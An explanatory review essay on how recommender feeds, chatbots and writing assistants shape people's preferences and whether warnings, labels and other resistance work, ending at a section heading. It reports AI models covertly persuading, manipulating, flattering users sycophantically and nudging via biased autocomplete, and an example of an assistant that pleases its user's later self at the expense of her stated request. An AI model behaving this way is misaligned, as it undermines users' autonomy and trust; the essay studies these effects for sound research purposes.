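# Can people resist AI systems that shape their preferences, and does resistance work?

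## What it means to shape preferences and to resist

An adaptive system is software that changes what it shows or says to a person based on what that person did earlier. Video feeds, shopping sites, writing aids and chatbots all do this. Recommender systems, a large family of adaptive systems, rank or select items by predicting how each person will respond. Adapting makes the software more useful but also lets it change its users. Preference-shaping is any change the system causes in what someone believes, chooses or wants, whether or not anyone intended it. Resistance is anything the person does to reduce that influence, from arguing with a chatbot to deleting an app.

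Much work on AI aims to build systems that satisfy human preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued that this aim is futile unless researchers account for AI's power to change those preferences. Resistance might be one safeguard, but the evidence on whether it works is easy to misread because people can feel much less influenced while being influenced as much as before.

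### The cycle behind a video feed

Suppose Dina opens a short-video app on the bus home and sees a clip of someone repairing an old wristwatch. She has no particular interest in watches, but the clip is soothing and she stays to the end. The app records the forty seconds she spent on it and raises its estimate of how long she will watch similar clips. The next evening, it shows her two more repair videos in place of other clips. She watches those too, and six weeks later she is bidding on a broken Seiko.

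This is a feedback loop in which the system influences behaviour and then learns from it. Dina never told the app anything. It used implicit signals, meaning behaviour that software treats as feedback, such as watch time. Explicit signals are deliberate, like pressing a "Not interested" button. YouTube lists likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys among its signals, and it also uses watch history, including how much of a video someone watched. TikTok (2023) describes a feed that starts from the interests a new user expresses and then adjusts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, emphasise the implicit signals. Other social networks have newcomers choose whom to follow, whereas TikTok starts with inferences from signals such as viewing time, which gives its users less explicit control.

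The loop can form quickly. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts that rewatched and liked any video on an assigned topic and followed its creator. On average, the gaming accounts' feeds shifted towards gaming after about 66 videos, and the food accounts' feeds shifted towards food after about 140. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts, and food made up 52% of those shown to the food accounts. Few people signal an interest that consistently, so a human viewer might well see a slower or weaker shift.

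A bot also has no tastes to change. Baumann and colleagues measured exposure, meaning what the system shows, so they tested only the half of the cycle that runs inside the software. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 review, distinguishes the two halves. In one kind of loop, a model retrains on reactions to its own recommendations, so items it never recommended get no feedback. In another, people's preferences change in response to the recommendations. Dina's story has both, and together they can lead a system to learn from preferences it has changed.

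Dina can break into the cycle at four points. First, she can use her own judgement, asking why the clip is there or deciding that being soothing doesn't make it worth an hour. This may change her mind without changing the feed. She can also alter the signals she sends. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Besides pressing buttons, these users deliberately clicked on some posts and hurried past others to influence what the system recommended. The paper opens with a student who skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. Such strategic behaviour means acting differently from how one otherwise would in order to change what the system learns and later shows.

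The other two points of resistance are further from what Dina sees on the screen. She can limit the data the company collects, for instance by switching off her watch history, or cut the connection by turning off personalization or leaving the app. The four forms of resistance address different problems. Carefully judging what she sees won't change her feed tomorrow, and hiding all her data won't stop a generic feed from drawing her in.

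### Finding a taste and making one

Dina's viewing time can't show whether the app found an interest in watches she already had or created one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that any claim of influence needs a baseline, and it uses the way a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe what Dina would have wanted if she had never installed the app, so researchers compare groups instead. The influence effect is the difference in beliefs, choices or wants between people exposed to a system's influence and comparable people who were not.

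In an awkward middle case, people discover what they like by trying it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats consumption as data that people use to work out their own tastes, and shows that how much they can learn depends on the pattern of past exposure. If every watch-repair clip came with the same piano music, Dina could not tell whether she liked the watch repair or the music. A company that controls which features appear together can speed up or slow down this learning, and its incentives may favour either.

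Some changes in what people choose come only from new information. If Dina learns from a clip that her phone charger is a fire hazard and buys another, her choice has changed, but she wanted a safe flat all along. Other changes affect the preferences themselves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A feed could strengthen Dina's desire for one more clip tonight without changing her settled wish to get to bed by eleven. Franklin and colleagues add preferences about preferences, such as the wish not to want the next clip so much.

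Choices can also shape preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm preference to start with. Part of Dina's enthusiasm may therefore come from her own clicking. Asking her about it can also change her answer, because the wording and order of survey questions affect what people report. That is a good reason to ask everyone in a study the same questions, including people the system never reached.

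### Reasons, tricks and pressure

How a preference is changed matters too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence that supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the other person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses that judgment by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more emphasis on awareness, defining manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

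Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, so manipulation is not always hidden. A graphic picture of smoking's effects on the body appeals to feelings, but it is not obviously manipulative. The definition matters for resistance because recognizing a trick may well stop it from working, whereas people usually know when someone is nagging them and still give in.

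Dina's feed fits none of this neatly. It showed her no arguments or lies. Most definitions of manipulation also involve an intent to influence, and probably nobody at the company wanted her to take up watches. Franklin and colleagues describe commercial recommenders as targeting behaviour, such as clicks and time spent, with preference change as a side effect. "Preference-shaping" is the safer term because it leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

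Dina may also be delighted with her watches. People pick up tastes they are glad to have from friends, teachers and libraries, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts learning and reflection among the ordinary ways preferences change. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason for using a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, makes similar allowances in its grading rules. Under these rules, a chatbot does not distort someone's values when it helps them put into words what they already cared about, or when their view shifts because it corrected a factual mistake.

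A person's being glad afterwards doesn't settle whether an AI system should have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries increases that more than pressing her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, and her later contentment can't settle whether the assistant should have served the earlier Alice or the later one.

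Franklin and colleagues would also consider people's preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might welcome a taste that came from learning but reject the same taste if it came from a technique designed to go unnoticed. This seems right, although a system could presumably shift those preferences too. Less influence is an improvement only where the person did not want the influence, since someone who resisted all of it would learn very little from a tutor.

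### What counts as success

In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people have feeds that contain a lot of crash-diet videos. For two weeks, a randomly chosen half press "Not interested" on every such video, and the other half just watch. The results below are invented, but any kind of resistance can be judged by the same six outcomes.

| Outcome | Question | Pressed the button | Just watched |
|---|---|---|---|
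| Felt protection | Do they say they are in control of their feed? | 80% yes | 45% yes |
| Recognition | Can they pick out the clips that push a diet? | 60% can | 60% can |
| Exposure | How much of the feed consists of diet videos? | 15% | 20% |
| Choice | Have they started a crash diet? | 12% have | 12% have |
| Belief or preference | How well do they think crash diets work, out of 10? | 6.1 | 6.1 |
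| Persistence | What do they answer a month after deleting the app? | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The button looks very successful in a survey of users. Such a survey measures felt protection, which is a person's own sense of being in control or unaffected, and studies have to check it against something else. A count of videos shows a real but modest gain. The button has no effect on what people do and think, perhaps because 15% is still enough to influence them, or because the videos they had already seen had influenced them. The last row matters because of this second possibility. A method that empties the feed today may leave last year's beliefs unchanged, and quitting an app does not by itself undo its earlier influence.

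A person may also recognize a sales trick and buy the product anyway, or stop buying it while wanting it as much as ever. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between people's stated preferences and their willingness to act on them. In one task, participants compared two invented food supplements. A chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics got more people to switch their preferred supplement than information cards did. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, or to consult a health adviser about it.

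### How researchers find out

A randomized experiment assigns people to groups by chance, so on average the groups are alike except for the treatment. Any later difference too large to be luck therefore comes from the treatment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes such an experiment at Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, the researchers gave each group extra recommendations from one category, such as television series.

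In nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, about a third of the 10,101 participants read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The cards were also slanted, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading, but not the effect of the reading itself. A test of resistance would ideally have three groups: people not exposed to the system's influence, people exposed to it, and people exposed to it while using the resistance method being tested.

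An algorithmic audit examines the system instead of the person. Researchers repeatedly give the system chosen inputs and infer from the outputs how it works. Because feeds respond to the individual, many audits use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that this keeps real users' activity from affecting the results. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran such accounts in pairs, in four sessions about a day apart, typically with 250 videos per session. In most pairs, the two accounts differed in a single respect, such as how long they watched. In one pair, both accounts behaved identically, to show how much two feeds diverge even when behavior is the same. Watching videos had the strongest effect on what the feed showed next.

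Audits that use bots can measure a good deal about exposure but nothing about belief, because bots have no beliefs. Realistic behaviour is also hard to simulate, as *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) notes. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), another TikTok audit, used new accounts with one interest each, in one location, for ten days, whereas real teenagers have several interests and a long history with the app. Results also date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues repeated audits from more than three years earlier and found that the situation had changed significantly. The data they requested from TikTok about their accounts suggested that the system may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests, so a button that seems to do nothing for a bot might still work for a person.

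Finally, the same reduction in influence can be reported as different figures. Suppose 30% of people choose a product when no system promotes it, 40% when a chatbot promotes it, and 36% when the chatbot promotes it after a warning. The warning cut the chatbot's influence from 10 percentage points to 6. That is a reduction of 4 points, or of 40% in the influence, or of 10% in the number of people choosing the product. All three figures are correct, but people writing press releases will tend to use the 40%. The gap between relative and absolute reductions is wider when the starting value is small. Cutting a topic from 2% of a feed to 1% halves it but removes only one video in every hundred.

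## How much adaptive systems change what people think and choose

### Predicted ratings and what people watch

Many recommender systems show people a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as four stars beside a film. Early experiments altered these predictions to test their influence. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) found that people shifted their own ratings towards the prediction even when the researchers had altered it, although users could also detect a system that distorted its predictions. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reported three laboratory experiments, including two in which participants rated television programmes straight after watching them. These ratings also moved towards the system's prediction, and larger distortions produced proportionally larger shifts. Psychologists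 call this anchoring, the tendency to judge by adjusting from a number one has just seen.

The experiments show a change in the ratings people report, but perhaps not in how much they like the programme. Participants had just watched it and could judge it for themselves, but someone hesitating between three stars and four might follow the prediction without liking the programme any more than before. The distorted predictions were bad guesses about people's tastes, but they influenced ratings because people thought they were good ones, and the shift depended on how reliable people thought the system was. A wrong prediction can then help to confirm itself when the resulting ratings are fed back into the system.

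A newer study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a model of Netflix viewing data to estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if the company ranked titles by popularity alone. Most of the extra viewing that recommendations produce came from matching titles to viewers, not just from displaying them. Adaptation therefore affects what people choose a good deal, though the system may only be good at finding tastes people already have. An experiment with the feed on X, described later, also measured political opinions.

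### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Changes of opinion are easier to study with chatbots, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 each time, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

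The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than instructing it to tell stories or reframe the issue in moral terms, but it also made the claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under a different one. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

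Chatbots can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Simply instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

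*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, though most of those studies used models that are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much more skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

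Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. The tests covered only typed conversation between strangers, so a friend or a doctor might do better than the debaters.

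In the same study, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the claims were inaccurate, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to resist by judging each claim on its merits.

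Effects are smaller where people probably hold firmer views. PsyPost described experiments in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, which is still a lot by the standards of political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

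### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, people discussed the issue because researchers had paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when the topic had to come up naturally. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice input and a phone app, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

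Covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare effects across different scales. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, covert argument would have shifted about 1 voter in 100, and the open conversation 21 in 100. The covert effect on this question was not distinguishable from zero, and the covert effect across all three questions was only marginally so.

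The main obstacle was getting the argument in front of people. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But rarity can't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions. Covert conversations typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones, and passing remarks are presumably a weak form of persuasion.

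Timing may also make the open conversation look more effective than it was. People gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. That is still less than a third of the open effect, and the comparison is shaky because users' own choice of topics determined who was in this subgroup.

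The covert persuasion was also partly detectable. The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were a little less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues used restrained instructions and did not train the models to persuade, so a company that pushed harder might persuade more people, though presumably more users would also notice. However, the researchers chose an issue on which few people have fixed opinions and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

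Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. The field experiment supports that view for chatbots that depend largely on the user to bring up a subject. It is less reassuring about Dina's video app, where the feed chooses the subjects.

### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that AI persuades by exploiting what it knows about each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and training others on details such as age, gender and party. This let them compare the gain in persuasion from personalization with the gain from other changes. The starting points differ from row to row, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

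| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the argument | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasiveness (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Switching to a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
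| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

Personalization added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5, though the gain was too consistent to be luck. The benefit of conversation may also come from adaptation, since a chatbot can answer each person's objections, but it could equally come from the extra claims that fit into a nine-minute conversation.

Other experiments found no clear gain from personalization. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave people's demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote each of them a message on one of four issues. Among 8,587 participants, targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*,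 Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school teaching with 1,819. They compared a generic message, a customized message and two kinds of conversation with GPT-4. Most of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customization nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. These experiments cannot rule out a gain of about a point, roughly the most that personalization added in the larger 2025 experiments.

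Argyle and colleagues' result for conversation conflicts with the last row of the table. They used short, six-turn exchanges and an older model, and one of their two conversational styles offered no new information, which may explain some of the gap.

Targeting can only help if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose there are two arguments for a new tax, one about cost and one about fairness. If each moves everybody by 6 points, it makes no difference who hears which. Now suppose each argument moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 2. Choosing a message at random gains 6 points on average, and perfect targeting gains 10. A system that picks the better argument 60% of the time gains 6.8. Small benefits from personalization could therefore mean that people respond in much the same way, or that the models predict poorly which argument will work. Hackenburg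 and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that people's responses differ only a little. The University of Oxford (2024), in its account of the GPT-4 study, suggested poor prediction as the reason, because language models cannot always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups.

Several studies found that targeting makes messages more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads worked better when they matched the reader's personality (the next section covers a warning against such ads). Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, on subjects from consumer products to politics. People rated these messages as more persuasive than generic ones, and the messages also did better on outcomes such as willingness to pay or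 donate. The ratings are weak evidence because, as Hölbling and colleagues note, they can overstate a message's real effect, but willingness to pay is stronger evidence. Personality may be a better guide than age or party to which wording will appeal, particularly when the aim is to sell something.

Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested messages on real people, then used machine learning to pick the best one for each group. On basic income, both randomly chosen and targeted messages moved opinion, but on an immigration policy only the targeted ones clearly did. Testing messages on people first is closer to how a recommender system works. GPT-4 had to predict from a short profile what would persuade someone, while a video app can show a viewer a clip, measure how long they watch and try again. The weak results for personalized arguments are therefore poor evidence that personalized feeds have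 little effect.

Private advice might also differ from politics. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long survey. People felt closer to the chatbot over time and became more willing to take its advice, even without personalization. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how these feelings would have changed without one.

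After the first session, people with the two personalized versions were less willing to take the advice. The researchers suggest reactance, an urge to push back against something that feels intrusive. If so, people resisted without being taught to. But the version with a memory had no stored information to use on the first day, so its different instructions may have put people off instead.

### Opinions now and wants later

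Most of these figures come from answers people gave within minutes of the message or conversation. When researchers followed up later, much of the effect had gone. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months after their contests with human experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

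A survey that asks only which side people are on might miss some changes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that personalized conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen those beliefs did not do so. Someone could leave a conversation with the same opinion but hold it less firmly when they hear the next argument.

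The follow-ups also mostly concern one or two conversations, whereas a feed can show someone the same subject every evening for a year. The eight-week field experiment came closer to that kind of repeated exposure, but the covert group averaged only two or three conversations in which basic income came up.

Opinions about policy are also a poor measure of what people want. Viewing figures and donations are better measures, but people can watch or give for other reasons, such as habit or politeness. To test whether an app can give people like Dina a lasting taste for old watches, researchers would have to show repair clips to a random half of them for several months, stop, and ask both halves a year later how they would like to spend a free weekend.

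## Warnings, labels and AI literacy lessons

If nine minutes with a chatbot can move someone's opinion by nine points out of 100, it might help to warn people beforehand that the chatbot will try to persuade them. A warning is easy to give, and it leaves people free to change their minds if the arguments are good. Psychologists call this forewarning, and they were testing it decades before persuasive chatbots existed. Experiments with AI have produced conflicting results. One warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence, while several others either changed nothing or mainly changed people's opinions of the software.

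### How a warning should work

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the best-known account, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, in 1994. As *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises it, people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic. For example, a dealer tells Dina that two other buyers have asked about the Seiko. She may raise her bid if she takes this as news, but if she recognises it as a way of hurrying her, it gives her no reason to pay more and may put her off. A warning lets her recognise the tactic in advance. It can also prompt counter-arguing, or thinking of objections to a message while hearing or reading it.

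This can go wrong at several points. Dina has to remember the warning when the message arrives, see that it applies, and find something in the message to object to. Then she has to discount the message by about the right amount, which is hard because she doesn't know how much it would otherwise have influenced her.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled the earlier experiments in two meta-analyses. People strengthened their own views and resisted when a topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when they went on to receive the message. On topics that mattered less, people who had heard only that a message was coming tended to agree with it before it arrived. Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning can threaten either someone's opinion or their self-image, and that the response depends on which it threatens. People presumably find it less embarrassing to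 have partly agreed already than to be persuaded by the message. On this account, a warning should work best when the message attacks an opinion that someone already holds.

### A warning that halved the shift

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Across both, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37%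 to 60%). It had no detectable effect on trust in generative AI as a whole, so people seem to have discounted what the model told them in that conversation without losing trust in the technology.

The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and version of the experiment before pooling. Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, and the estimates that are most precise in points may not be the most precise as percentages.

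Suppose a warning halves the shift on two issues, from 4 points to 2 on housing and from 12 points to 6 on immigration. The simple average of the shifts without a warning is 8 points. If the housing experiment is much bigger, the pooled reduction will be close to the 2-point reduction on housing, say 2.4 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, although the warning removed half of the shift on both issues.

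Something similar probably happened here. The warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points in the housing experiment and by more than 3 points in the other. The pooled estimate of 2.06 is much closer to the housing result. The shift without a warning varied so much between topics that the confidence interval for its average runs from 0.50 to 16.34. The 48% is therefore a better estimate of the relative reduction than 2.06 divided by 8.42, but 2 points is still a fair description of the warning's typical effect on the scale.

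The 8.42 points also mix persuasion with ordinary drift in people's answers. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without any persuasion, because extreme answers are partly chance. The chatbot argued against each person's starting position, except for people near the middle of the scale, where the direction was random, so the drift mostly ran the way the chatbot was arguing. The experiments had no comparison group that talked about something else. The comparison between people with and without the warning is still sound, since both groups should drift equally.

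If anything, the drift makes the warning look less effective than it was. If 3 points of an 8-point shift were drift, and a warning cut the total to 4, the total would have halved but persuasion would have fallen by 80%, from 5 points to 1. On the other hand, people who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might not like to admit that it did. The housing experiment partly guarded against this by having people decide which of two non-profits should receive $100, but the other four measures were opinions they reported straight after the conversation.

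### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Writing assistants can influence people without openly arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their text and secretly favoured one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

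Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up in 2026 with two experiments involving 2,582 people. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

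*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some with suggestions that favoured it. The opinions of those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

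The second experiment tested warnings. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

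Part of the trouble may be that people couldn't find the bias even when they knew to look for it. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Each suggestion may well be reasonable on its own, because the bias lies in which suggestions the AI leaves out.

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three further explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. In the first two cases, people are swayed by their own essay, and a warning about the software gives them no reason to distrust the essay. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

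Naaman's own habit is to write down some thoughts before turning to AI. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a test of a similar approach with trainee teachers. One group chose a teaching plan, gave a reason and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation, while another saw the recommendation first. Bad advice had less influence on the group that judged first. This approach works by changing the order of the steps, so people don't need to recognise that the advice is misleading.

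### Flattery with a label on it

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who sought advice about a conflict from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship than those who used a less flattering one. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the harm.

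Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw a banner above the whole conversation that said only that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third group's banner also said that this behaviour had harmed other people's relationships and well-being. A comparison group saw no banner.

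The two sycophancy labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The labels had no detectable effect on how much people believed they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

The labels' effects on perception and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The strongest label lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 by which it lowered perceived objectivity, though the 0.09 could easily be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the data cannot rule out a benefit of 0.20 on people's belief that they were right. The data are clearer on making amends, where the same label could have helped by at most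 0.09. Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the evidence that it influenced people comes from the earlier study.

None of the labels changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy influences people through these feelings, so warnings may not address what makes it work. They cite older research in which flattery affected people even when they recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that they have been flattered themselves.

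### Labels that name the author

Many proposed rules would require a simpler label that identifies text or a chatbot as AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such a label with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

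The messages increased support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by about a tenth of a point, with a confidence interval of nearly two points either way. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. A plainer label might reduce the messages' effect slightly more, but it would have to work much better to cancel an increase of almost ten points.

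*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. This does not contradict the findings of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured changes in people's own opinions rather than their judgments of the arguments. *Sensed but Not Told* draws the same distinction from several earlier studies, in which disclosure changed how people evaluated AI-generated content more readily than what they chose or shared.

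Lawmakers have nonetheless taken up labels. The European Union's AI Act requires labelling of AI-generated or manipulated content, and Gallegos and colleagues also list two US bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act. For chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill, S9051B, on AI companions for minors. They note that recent proposals focus on disclosing that the chatbot is AI. In their experiment, a label disclosing this was the only one that had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, including trust.

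People may still have a right to know when they are talking to a machine or reading something a machine wrote. A label can tell them this without making them harder to persuade. It becomes a problem if legislators treat it as protection against influence and do nothing about the influence itself.

### Warnings about targeting and about mistakes

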